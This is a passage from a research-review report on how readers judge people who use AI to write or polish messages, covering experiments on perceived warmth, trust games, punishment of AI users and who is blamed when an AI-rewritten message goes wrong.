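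Their collection probably exaggerates how often this happens, because they searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and people rarely post about a rewrite that nobody minded. Even so, a few recipients reacted well. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to conversations they had been avoiding, and she decided that he cared.

People interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), all of whom had used AI for advice on communicating, were more forgiving. A few thought it insincere or perfunctory when others did this, but most took it as a sign of effort. One nearly cried on learning that her mother had consulted AI about how to talk to her. Their own habits may have made them charitable, and some were only imagining how they would react to finding out. Also, the mother had asked for advice, which is easier to see as effort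 than having a chatbot write the message. Owen's reaction may likewise depend on whether he pictures Ruth worrying over her wording or pasting in three lines and pressing send.

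## Why known AI help changes the reader's view of the sender

Suppose Ruth tells Owen that a chatbot reworded her note. He still has to decide what the help reveals about her. He might think her colder than the note suggested, or lazy, or slightly dishonest. He might only decide that the note is a poor guide to what she is like. Any of these reactions could cause the AI penalty, the drop in a reader's opinion of a sender who had AI help, but the effect on Ruth depends on which one it is. If readers simply dislike AI, they will think less of her for using it in any message. If AI help makes a message less revealing of its sender, she loses credit for her kind messages but may also be forgiven some of her harsh ones.

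### A label weakens a message as evidence

Khadpe, Wenzel and their co-authors argue that AI help makes messages less revealing of the sender's character. They point out that many people trust a colleague who thanks the cleaning staff every day without prompting, but doubt a manager who does so only after a reminder from human resources, because the reminder could have produced the same thanks whether or not the manager was grateful. They think readers treat AI help in a similar way. Readers assume that warm people find kind words easily and that cold people find boasts and accusations easily, so unaided words are better evidence of either kind of character. The researchers call the strength of this evidence signal diagnosticity.

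In an experiment, 119 people imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John, and then hearing harsh criticism of the plan at a community meeting. They then received a text in which John either apologised for the changes he had suggested or blamed them for the changes they had suggested. ChatGPT wrote both texts, but only half of each group saw the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

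Participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. From these two ratings the researchers calculated a signal-validity score:

signal validity for warmth = *W* / (*W* + *C*)

*W* is the rating for a warm person and *C* is the rating for a cold one. If a participant gives 8 for warm and 3 for cold, the score is 8 / (8 + 3), or about 0.73, so the message is good evidence of warmth. Ratings of 6 and 6 give a score of 0.5, so the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. A score below 0.5 means the message is evidence of coldness.

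Without a label, the apology scored 0.75 on average and the accusation 0.39. With a label, both scored 0.50.

The scores are easier to interpret if we treat the ratings as probabilities. Dividing a score by one minus the score then gives the factor by which the message should change a reader's odds that the sender is warm. Suppose Owen puts the odds that Ruth is warm at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. An unlabelled apology multiplies the odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which makes them 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. An unlabelled accusation multiplies them by 0.39 / 0.61, or about 0.64, which lowers the probability from 60% to 49%. A labelled message of either kind multiplies them by 1, so the probability stays at 60%.

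This calculation is only a guide, because a rating from 1 to 9 is not a probability. The evidence for the accusation is also weaker than the two matching scores make it seem, because the rise in the accusation's score from 0.39 to 0.50 was not significant when the researchers tested it separately. The label's effect differed significantly between the two messages, but the large drop for the apology could account for that by itself.

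In a second experiment with 280 people, Khadpe and colleagues added two messages that John might send if the plan had won praise. In one he thanked the participant for helping, and in the other he called himself "the mastermind behind the best parts of the plan". This time participants rated John himself on eight traits, such as kind, trustworthy and unfriendly, and the researchers combined the ratings into a warmth score from 1 to 7.

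| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with a label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23, within chance |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14, within chance |

The label made John seem clearly less warm when he thanked or apologised, but had no detectable effect when he bragged or blamed. His ratings for bragging and blaming were near the middle of the scale, so they had plenty of room to fall. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small change. By a rough calculation, the results for bragging are compatible with a change anywhere from a drop of 0.3 to a rise of 0.8, but not with a drop as large as the one for thanks.

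The small rises in warmth may not mean that readers found John kinder. Two of the eight traits, assertive and competitive, counted against warmth, so his score would have gone up even if using AI only made him seem less sure of himself.

Labels also reduced the difference between messages but did not remove it. Without labels, John seemed 1.75 points warmer when he apologised than when he blamed, and with them the difference was 0.53 points. The remaining difference may come from what John did, since accepting fault is considerate whoever chooses the words.

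Readers are partly right to discount an AI-assisted message. Chen and Chen found that AI polishing hides some of the sender's mood.

John's ratings for competence, which covered traits such as intelligence and skill, followed a different pattern. They fell from an average of 4.70 to 4.09 when a label was present, and the fall did not differ significantly between the four messages. The label may make a message weaker evidence about its sender, but that doesn't easily explain this fall, because a text about a neighbourhood fair is weak evidence of intelligence even without a label. Readers seem to treat the use of AI itself as evidence, because someone who needs help with a four-sentence text looks less able.

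### Why readers think the sender used AI

The reasons participants gave fit this explanation. Khadpe and colleagues asked the 139 people who had seen a label why John had used AI, and sorted their answers into 145 reasons. About half of these (73) were that he needed help finding the words. One participant, for example, thought he "couldn't figure out the right words to use". Another 30 were that the topic was sensitive, and 22 were that he was short of time. Only 11 were that he was lazy, and only 9 were that he lacked regard for the person he was writing to.

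Most readers seem to have believed that John had the feeling but couldn't express it. That would make him look less articulate and leave them unsure how strong the feeling was. The researchers counted laziness as a lack of competence, although laziness about a thank-you note could equally suggest not caring. Even if laziness were counted as not caring, only 20 of the 145 explanations would be unkind.

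The question may have encouraged charity, because asking what had led John to use AI implied that he had a reason. The label also mentioned only "parts" of the message, and readers are harsher when they know that AI did more. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 103 comments from participants described AI use as showing too little effort or independence, and these comments became more severe as the stated share of AI writing rose. One participant, told that AI wrote 70% of a text, complained that the author had hardly bothered to proofread it.

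### Effort, deceit and dislike of AI

A penalty could have at least three other explanations. Readers may resent the lack of effort, because they think a friend who apologises should take some trouble over it. They may feel deceived, because the sender presented borrowed words as personal. Or they may dislike AI and think less of anyone who uses it. The table compares the predictions of these explanations with those of the idea that AI help weakens the evidence.

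| Explanation | AI help with a kind message | AI help with a harsh message | Help from a person instead | Sender is open about the help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker evidence | Sender seems less warm | Sender seems less cold | Similar to AI help | Penalty remains |
| Missing effort | Sender seems less warm | Little change, or slightly worse | Similar to AI help | Penalty remains |
| Deceit | Sender seems less warm and less honest | Sender seems less honest | Similar, if hidden | Penalty shrinks a lot |
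| Dislike of AI | Sender seems worse | Sender seems worse | No penalty | Penalty remains |

A general dislike of AI explains the results least well. It would have made John seem less warm whatever he wrote, but the researchers detected no loss of warmth when he bragged or blamed. It would also lead people to judge practical uses of AI about as harshly as personal ones. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Scott Claessens and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 3,935 British participants judged people who handed tasks over to AI, from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants saw people who used AI for personal messages as lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy, but were far less critical of those who used it for code or schedules. Dislike of AI could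 still have contributed to the fall in John's competence rating, which happened whatever he wrote.

Comparing AI help with help from another person can help show whether readers react to AI itself or to the sender's reduced effort. *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023) reports an experiment in which 208 people imagined a close friend who offered them support, gave them advice or celebrated their birthday. The friend did this alone, with AI or with another person's help. Participants thought the friend who used AI had made less effort than the friend who acted alone. They were also less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of the friend's commitment. Their ratings of a friend who had a person's help did not differ significantly from their ratings of one who used AI. Only about 70 people judged each kind of friend, so the experiment could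 have missed a small extra penalty for AI.

Wei, Kang and Liu found a similar overlap in *What if I Use Help for This?* (2023). They asked 114 Americans about 25 things that friends do for each other, such as writing a birthday card. Participants rated how inappropriate it would be for a friend to get help from AI, or from an online community such as Reddit, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.02 for AI and 3.78 for the online community, and people who objected to AI help with an activity mostly objected to human help with it too (r = 0.81). They objected more to both when the activity seemed to need sincerity or personal judgement.

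Both studies are now old, and their participants had little experience with chatbots. Asking strangers on Reddit for help is also unusual. Owen might mind less if Ruth had asked a colleague to look over her email, which people did long before AI.

Studies of senders who admit to using AI help test whether deceit explains readers' harsher judgments. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three studies of an apology after a conflict at work. Participants found the apology less genuine and were less willing to forgive when the person chose to use AI tools for it, and admitting this did not reduce the effect. According to a University of Guelph article, Claessens and colleagues found that participants judged people harshly for using AI on love letters, vows and apologies, even when they used it only for ideas and feedback, copied nothing word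 for word and were open about it.

If concealment were the main cause, admitting the AI use should have removed most of the penalty. But a person who confesses to using a chatbot for an apology may still seem deceitful, because they may seem to be claiming remorse that they don't feel. This reaction is very close to treating the apology as weak evidence, except that the reader concludes the remorse is false instead of being unsure. The reasons that Khadpe and colleagues collected suggest that being unsure was more common, at least when a friend had used AI for part of a text.

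### Whether effort and weak evidence can be separated

The possibility that readers penalize senders for missing effort is much harder to rule out. Zhu and Molnar's second experiment doesn't separate it from the possibility that the text is weak evidence of the sender's feelings, because the two ratings that together accounted for the penalty covered both mental effort and how well the text reflected those feelings.

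The explanations also overlap, since effort can make a message believable. Claessens and colleagues conclude that people value the time spent on a task, but also take reduced effort as a sign that the person is less authentic and cares less about the task. On this view, the message is weak evidence because it took little effort, and the two explanations make the same predictions.

The two explanations differ only if readers think the sender owes them effort. In that case, a sender who saves effort has failed in a duty, whatever the message shows about character. But nobody owes a friend an effortful brag or a carefully composed accusation, so the duty explanation also predicts a penalty for thanks and apologies and none for brags and blame. Khadpe and colleagues' clearest results therefore fit both explanations. A rise in warmth when AI helps with a harsh message would distinguish them, because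 only the weak-evidence explanation predicts it, but Khadpe and colleagues' evidence is weakest on this point. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise of 0.2 points would take nearly 500 people in each group, not 35.

*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that people felt more strongly that a writer should disclose AI use when the AI was more involved, but the writer's effort made little difference. This is slight evidence against the idea that readers judge senders by their effort, although thinking that someone should mention AI is different from thinking less of them. By contrast, one person interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* said that a man's use of AI showed how hard he was trying to understand and maintain their relationship. If readers can see AI use as a sign of either effort or a lack of it, their view of the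 sender probably depends more on how they imagine the sender used the tool than on the tool itself.

### Personal messages, practical messages and the amount of help

*Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?* (Liu, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) tested, before ChatGPT existed, whether the penalty depends on what an email is for. The experiment used 12 emails, all written by people. Some were practical, such as a question to a shop about growing tomatoes indoors, some were more personal, such as a party invitation, and some were very personal, such as condolences on the death of a pet. Each of 147 online workers read all 12. A line above each email stated that the sender had written it, that the sender had used "a smart auto-complete system", or that an advanced AI system had written it for the sender. The study therefore covered predictive text and full generation, not rewriting.

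*The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, April 2026) studied a situation closer to rewriting. Its 547 participants read either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. After reading it, they learned that it had been written by JT alone, by an AI tool without any oversight from JT, or by JT with an AI tool that helped "refine and present their thoughts". They then rated how dependable, honest, reliable, sincere and trustworthy JT seemed.

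The table gives the average trust ratings from both experiments. The 2022 ratings run from 1 to 5 and the 2026 ratings from 1 to 7, so the two can't be compared directly.

| Message | Person wrote it | AI helped | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical email (2022) | 3.40 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| More personal email (2022) | 3.93 | 3.81 | 3.71 |
| Very personal email (2022) | 4.59 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Work email about remote work (2026) | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
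| Social media post about remote work (2026) | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

Liu and colleagues found that people trusted condolences more than product questions, whether a person or AI had written them. The higher trust in AI-written condolences, which surprised the researchers, therefore reflects the type of email rather than the use of AI. The measures of trust also differed, since participants rated whether they expected the customer to buy for a product question and whether the sender was really concerned for a condolence. It is fairer to compare human-written and AI-written emails of the same type. On that comparison, fully AI-written condolences lost the most trust, 0.41 points against 0.28 for the practical emails. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction as those in the British studies of love letters and computer code.

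Liu and colleagues also interviewed ten students, all of whom thought an autonomous AI tool was inappropriate for very personal emails. One worried about taking a sentence of condolence to heart and later learning that the AI had written it. Yet several had barely thought about AI while rating the emails. One student forgot the line above the email because the writing sounded natural and included a "haha".

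This forgetfulness may be one reason the penalties in the 2022 experiment are small. It also appeared in the study by Sahebi and colleagues, who told participants who had written the text and then immediately asked them to name the writer. Only 4% answered wrongly when JT had written it alone, but 18% did when JT had used AI for help, and nearly all of these named a human as the sole author. The main analysis left out the participants who answered wrongly, but including them gave the same pattern. Outside an experiment, though, many readers may miss a short notice at the bottom of an email.

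Readers' trust in JT fell by 1.42 points when AI wrote JT's work email, but by 0.15 when JT used AI to refine it. The smaller drop is within chance, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a drop of much more than 0.4 for refinement. Refining a social media post with AI lowered trust by 0.79 points. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect personal expression on social media, whereas at work they see AI as a productivity tool as long as a person stays in charge. The researchers had also made the post more informal than the email, so part of the difference may come from the text.

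Across the email and the post together, participants were slightly less inclined to think that a message refined with AI expressed what JT really believed. Their willingness to use its information when forming their own opinion did not fall significantly. The version that AI wrote alone did worse on both measures, but it was an extreme case, described as written without any oversight from JT and therefore hardly JT's message at all.

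### Emails from a manager

*Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 1,158 American professionals in which Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman compared light and heavy AI help. Participants read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals and imagined that either their supervisor or they themselves had sent it. The researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited. AI help ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt, which some participants also saw.

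About 93% of participants agreed that the supervisor was the author of the lightly edited email, but only 25% agreed when AI had done most of the writing and they couldn't see the prompt. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83% thought the supervisor sincere after light AI help, compared with 40% to 52% after heavy help. The share who found the email professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%.

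In USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*, Cardon says a little editing carries "almost no penalty". The figures are better evidence of a difference between light and heavy help than of this claim. The help ranged from low to high, and there seems to have been no unaided email, so the 83% for light help might have been 90% if the supervisor had written alone.

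Participants objected in harsher terms than John's friends had. They called heavy AI use by a supervisor lazy, insincere or dishonest, and some said that a manager should be able to write a simple email. Cardon was surprised by how indignant many of them were. They probably reacted this way partly because congratulations are personal, even at work, and partly because employees may think their manager owes them a few minutes. Still, a majority said they had no problem with a supervisor using AI for such an email, so many people who thought less of the sender didn't object to the practice.

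Participants were more lenient with themselves, rating an email they imagined sending much the same whether AI had done a little or a lot. Cardon's explanation is that people assume they check their own AI-written emails to make sure they reflect their own voice, but picture a manager not bothering to. If so, readers are partly judging how they imagine the email was written, and they imagine this unkindly when the sender has power over them. Owen and Ruth are colleagues of similar standing, so Owen has less reason to judge her that way.

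Two older studies also suggest that limited AI help does little harm. Glikson and Asscher found no loss of authenticity when the person apologising chose only one of three available AI tools. They suggest that limited use keeps the final wording closer to what the person originally meant. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) compared reactions to essays and stories after readers learned that ChatGPT had generated or edited them. Learning that ChatGPT had generated the text lowered every rating for both kinds of writing. Learning that it had edited the text lowered ratings only for stories, which readers found less creative and less well organised. These ratings were of the writing, though, and readers can rate an essay lower without thinking its author is less kind.

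### A friendlier version of one's own draft

None of these experiments tested exactly what Ruth did when she wrote a blunt message, had AI change its tone and sent the result to someone who later learned that AI had helped. The experiment with the refined work email comes closest, but every participant who read the email saw the same text, so it shows how readers react to hearing that AI refined a message, not how they react to what a rewrite adds. Joos and colleagues used real rewrites, but measured trust before telling participants that AI was involved.

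Ruth's note is mainly a practical work email, so Owen's trust in her would probably fall only a little if he has a fairly accurate idea of what the chatbot did. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted news headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed that no person had been involved. Owen could make the same assumption if Ruth only says that she "used ChatGPT". He would then be closer to the readers who thought AI had written JT's email, who gave much lower ratings.

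Fixing Ruth's spelling would remove a clue about how careful she is, but making her note friendlier also replaces the clues Owen would use to judge her warmth. If readers discount what the tool supplied, he should stop giving her credit for the good wishes and thanks, but still take the request and the date as hers. Khadpe and colleagues' experiments couldn't test whether readers discount so selectively, because the label covered unspecified "parts" of the message.

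This would do Ruth little harm if Owen already likes her, but more if the friendly note had begun to change his poor opinion of her.

Owen could also see Ruth's request as considerate, because she noticed that her draft was harsh and did something about it, much as the mother who consulted AI was trying to speak to her daughter more kindly. But he might equally conclude that the harsh version is what Ruth really thinks and the kind one only presents it more gently. The experiments do little to predict which view he would take, because none of them told readers that a sender had started from a colder draft.

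"I know how busy things have been" would be the hardest line to defend. Owen can accept that a chatbot turned an order into a question, since Ruth did want the figures. But there she claims to know about his workload, and once he learns that the chatbot wrote it, he has good reason to ask whether she had thought about his week at all.

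## Whether readers act on a lower opinion of the sender

Owen could decide Ruth is a little lazy for using a chatbot and still send her the figures that afternoon. Readers lose nothing by giving a harsh rating, so the ratings don't show whether he would treat her any worse. Several newer experiments put real money at stake, and one tested whether a colleague would still take the sender's advice.

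### The trust game

Economists often measure behavioural trust with the trust game. Player A starts with some points and chooses how many to send to player B. The experimenter triples whatever A sends, and B then decides how much to give back.

Suppose Owen is A and starts with 10 points, each worth ten cents. He sends Ruth 6 and keeps 4. She receives 18 and returns 8, so he finishes with 12 points and she keeps 10. Both have done better than if he had sent nothing. But Ruth could have kept all 18 and left him with 4. Owen's final total is

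10 − *x* + *y*

where *x* is what he sends and *y* is what Ruth returns, which can be anything from 0 to 3*x*. He gains only if *y* is larger than *x*, and no rule obliges her to return anything. Sending points therefore makes him vulnerable to her, as in Mayer's definition of trust.

In *The determinants of trust*, a study of large samples in six countries, the first players in a trust game sent an average of 6 points out of 10, and only 5% sent none. The number sent depends on more than trust. A generous player might send points without expecting any back, and a cautious one might keep his points even if he thought the other player was honest. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews the game's limitations. These matter less when researchers assign messages to readers at random, because each group should then contain about as many generous and cautious people as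 the others.

### Messages written with predictive text

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) added a message to the game. Before A chose, B wrote a short note to persuade A to send more. Half of the writers had a predictive text tool, based on GPT-3.5, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for about a second and a half. They could accept it with the Tab key or type over it. The other half wrote unaided. The two experiments had 1,637 American participants, and the researchers published their main analysis plans for both before collecting data.

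In the first experiment, 94 people wrote messages and 602 others each read one. Some readers learned that the writer had been able to use an AI tool, some that the writer had not, and some only that the writer might have used one. The three groups did not differ significantly in how many points they sent or how much they said they trusted the writer. The evidence that this information had no effect is stronger for the ratings than for the points. The researchers calculated that the ratings were 37 times as likely if the information had no effect as if it had one, but the points were only four times as likely.

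In the second experiment, 493 readers each played eight rounds with different writers, half of whom had used the tool. Some readers saw whether the writer of each message had AI help, and the others never saw this. This time, messages written without AI earned slightly more points, but the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Ratings of trust, competence, benevolence and integrity again showed no meaningful difference.

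The small negative effect did not detectably depend on whether readers knew about the AI, so it is unlikely to be a penalty for using AI and more likely to come from the wording. Purcell and colleagues found that the AI-assisted messages were longer and warmer, but scored lower on a software measure of personal, honest-sounding language. They also contained fewer words about numbers. This could matter because a definite promise, such as "I'll send back 15 points", is one of the most useful things B can write. If the tool supplies warm generalities instead, A has less to rely on, much as when Ruth's chatbot turned a deadline into a shared plan. The researchers did not test this explanation.

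AI-assisted messages also tended to earn fewer points when the tool had written more of the words, but this was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Readers' stated trust did not fall. Most writers had either accepted almost no suggestions or let the tool write nearly everything, so the data provide little evidence about moderate use. People who accepted every suggestion may also have cared less about their messages.

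The clearest benefit of the tool was speed. The researchers divided the points each message earned by the time its writer had spent on it. In the second experiment, writers with AI earned more points per minute whether or not readers knew about the help. In the first, they did so only when readers weren't told who had used it. This measure strongly favours fast writers. A note that takes 30 seconds and earns 4 points scores 8 points a minute, while one that takes two minutes and earns 6 points scores 3, although its writer earns more money. The result means that AI saved writers time with little loss of trust, not that readers trusted them more.

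### Why the penalty did not appear

Purcell and colleagues found that readers' opinions of the writers hardly fell, so their results don't support the conclusion that readers disapprove of AI help but cooperate anyway. It is unclear why a label that made John seem less warm when he apologised made so little difference here.

The most likely reason is the kind of message. Players were strangers who dealt with each other once, for money, and nobody expected heartfelt messages. "You can trust me" is also weak evidence of honesty even when a person writes every word, since a cheat has as much reason to write it as anyone else. AI help can't make that evidence much weaker, but it could take more away from an apology to a friend.

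Readers may also have seen little harm in the tool. The researchers supplied it, so its use was little evidence of a writer's character, and writers could refuse any suggestion. Readers in the first experiment learned only that the writer could use AI, not how much of the message it had written. Ruth, by contrast, chose to open a chatbot, and it replaced her whole draft.

Purcell and colleagues distinguish trust based on reasons, which their game measures, from trust based on feeling, which matters more between friends. They did not test friendships or repeated contact, and they think repeated AI use could strengthen trust, by making messages clear and consistent, or weaken it. Owen will hear from Ruth again next quarter, and what he learns about her this time will affect how he reads her next message.

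One small project, Dempsey's Princeton undergraduate thesis *Just You, Me, and ChatGPT* (2026), did test rewriting in games of this kind. People exchanged messages before playing trust and coordination games. In one condition, a language model edited the messages for tone and clarity, and in another it summarised them and pointed out opportunities for mutual benefit. Dempsey recommends caution where trusting a partner is difficult, and is more optimistic where the players' interests fully align. In an exploratory analysis, both kinds of help improved the players' payoffs when the original messages were in poor English, so a rewrite may do more for a colleague who struggles with the language than for Ruth.

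### When readers know nothing about the AI

Readers may treat a sender better because of AI help they don't know about. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 802 British readers 20p in each of four rounds of a trust game. Each round paired them with the writer of a paragraph about a political issue. The writers wrote some of the paragraphs themselves. AI generated the others from the writers' bullet points, and the writers could then edit them. Nobody mentioned AI to the readers.

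Readers sent an average of 1.56p more to writers who had used AI. Röttger and colleagues used earlier readers' ratings of the same paragraphs to measure how much AI had changed the impression each writer made. The advantage was 2.49p where the impression had changed greatly and 0.58p where it had changed little. In the wider study, AI had generally made writers seem more confident, better informed and friendlier.

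This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that uninformed readers credit the sender for a chatbot's work, and shows that they will also risk money on that judgment. The gain would probably be smaller when AI rewrites a message than when it generates one. When the AI started from an author's full paragraph, it changed readers' impressions by about half as much as when it started from bullet points. The texts were also opinions written for strangers, not messages to a particular person.

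A charity experiment suggests that such a gain can disappear once the reader knows AI was involved. Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does*, gave people fundraising letters written by humans or by AI, some then edited by the other. When nobody disclosed AI involvement, every kind of letter increased donations by a similar amount. Disclosure eliminated the increase, even for letters that a person had written and AI had only edited, which is close to Ruth's case. A fundraising letter may depend more on the reader's sympathy than a note in a trust game does, which could explain why disclosure did more harm here than in Purcell and colleagues' experiments.

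### When AI makes the decision

People react more strongly when AI replaces the other person's judgement as well as their wording. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games, including a trust game in which the first player chose whether to trust a partner. ChatGPT sometimes decided for the partner, who still received the winnings. When first players knew that a person would decide, 74% chose to trust, compared with 62% when they knew ChatGPT would.

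Participants who knew only that their partner might have let ChatGPT decide behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected many partners to use it. Those who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were about as considerate whether their partner had chosen this or the computer had imposed it at random. They seem to have been reacting to the machine rather than punishing their partners for using it. Ruth's chatbot made no decisions for her, so Owen has less reason to be wary in this way. He might have more reason if he suspected that a chatbot also decided whom she reminded and when.

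### Paying to punish AI users

A player who sends fewer points in a trust game protects their own money. Punishment is a stricter test of disapproval, because the punisher pays and gains nothing. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, tested whether people would pay to reduce the earnings of others who had used AI.

In the first phase, people counted a particular emoji in five crowded grids and earned 20p for each correct count. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always right. In the second phase, 491 British adults each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on reducing the bonuses of workers who had answered all five correctly and earned £1. Each penny they spent destroyed 5p of a worker's bonus. Each participant made this choice in 13 cases, one of which counted for real.

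The table gives the average share of the bonus that participants destroyed. The researchers had recorded some workers' use of the model directly and asked the others to report their own.

| Tasks on which the worker used the model | Use recorded by the software | Use reported by the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 4 | 29.6% | 28.4% |
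| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model, so some were willing to hurt a stranger for no apparent reason. Workers who relied on the model throughout therefore lost about 26 percentage points more than those without access. Workers who said they had never used the model lost slightly more than those whose records proved it, presumably because some participants didn't believe them.

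Destroying 36p cost a participant only about 7p, and half of the participants destroyed no more than a fifth of the bonus even when the worker had used the model every time. Participants also compared 13 workers who differed only in their access to AI and their use of it, which drew attention to both. But the result was much the same when the researchers looked only at each participant's first set of decisions, so it did not depend on judging the cases one after another.

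More importantly, the experiment concerned paid work, not a message. Workers who pressed the button received a bonus for counting they had not done, and participants may have thought it undeserved, whereas Ruth was not paid for each polite sentence.

The pattern is similar in other paid work. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), a later version of *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), reports 13 studies, with 4,956 participants in total, in which people paid workers less for using AI. They did so both in imagined cases and when the money went to real gig workers. The cuts depended on how much effort workers seemed to have made and how far the main creative contribution seemed to be their own. Workers who kept control of the main creative work avoided most of the loss. Someone who drafts a message and has AI adjust its tone keeps more control than someone who asks AI to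 write the whole thing, so even a paid writer might lose little for a rewrite.

### Advice from a colleague who used ChatGPT

Messages at work usually ask for something less visible than money, such as agreement. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, Karabelnicoff and Madsen tested whether an AI label makes an email less persuasive. They analysed the answers of 232 office workers, who read emails in which one employee of an invented London marketing agency asked another for advice and got a reply. People had written every email, but half of the participants saw replies signed off with "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

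Participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the first employee was to follow the advice, before and after reading the exchange. The email raised this estimate by about 7 points less when it carried the label. The argument's quality and the adviser's reliability mattered much more. A strong argument raised the estimate by about 19 points more than a weak one, and a knowledgeable, helpful adviser raised it by about 21 points more than an unreliable one.

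The label did not detectably change the weight participants gave to either. Karabelnicoff and Madsen also compared the answers with a Bayesian model, which calculates how far a rational reader should revise a belief given the starting belief, the strength of the argument and the reliability of its source. The model accounted for about 86% of the variation in final estimates with or without the label. Readers therefore seem to have reasoned as usual except for subtracting a fairly fixed amount for AI, though those who liked AI subtracted less.

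"Edited by ChatGPT" describes what Ruth did more accurately than most labels in this research. But the participants predicted what somebody else would do instead of deciding whether to take the advice themselves. They may have expected other people to mind the AI more than they minded it themselves.

A larger experiment on political messages gives some reason to suspect this. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans AI-generated arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, and varied what they told readers about the source. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, the messages moved readers' views by almost 10 points on average with or without an “AI-generated” label, although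 most readers believed the label. The two experiments also differ in what they asked people to trust, since advice from a colleague depends more on who wrote it than a policy argument does.

### From opinion to action

These experiments provide little evidence that readers judge AI users harshly but treat them just as well. Purcell and colleagues found almost no fall in either ratings or points. In the emoji experiment, participants who thought workers were lazier for using the model tended to destroy more of those workers' bonuses (r = 0.43), although some may have adjusted their ratings to justify doing so. The office workers expected a label to make advice less effective, but they expected a poor argument to weaken it far more.

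Whether AI help lowers a reader's opinion of the sender seems to depend on how much effort the reader thinks the sender owed. A worker owes effort in return for a bonus, and a friend may owe some in an apology, but a stranger in a trust game owes very little. No experiment in this report measured a reader's opinion of someone they knew and then tracked how they treated that person, so whether a lower opinion changes that treatment is untested for people like Owen and Ruth.

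Owen is also unlikely to do anything as drastic as destroying a bonus. Withholding the figures would cause trouble for him too. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that disapproval outside the laboratory may take subtler forms, such as less cooperation, a worse performance review or exclusion from a project. Owen might answer Ruth's next reminder a day later, or not offer to help when she is short of time, and neither would necessarily connect his behaviour with the chatbot.

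## Who is blamed when a message goes wrong

A rewritten message can do damage. Suppose Owen is preparing figures for Ruth and writes "I should probably have them by Thursday", but his rewriting tool turns this into a promise. He sends it, and Ruth gives the date to her manager. The figures aren't ready on Thursday, and the manager has to present an incomplete report. Ruth will probably blame Owen, whose name is on the email. If he explains what the tool did, she might also blame the tool, the company that makes it, or their employer for installing it. The manager might blame Ruth for relying on one line in an email.

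### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the idea to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the person closest to the technology protects its reputation but harms that person.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the trouble. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed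 it mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

Elish describes a similar pattern after the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

Owen's position looks similar to the operators', on a smaller scale. Software chose the words of the promise, and he takes the blame for it. But he had far more control than they did, because he could have read the sentence before sending it.

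### The reversal in failed conversations

Hohenstein and Jung found that when a conversation failed, participants trusted their partner more and held them less responsible if AI was present. They had expected participants to trust such a partner least and hold them most responsible.

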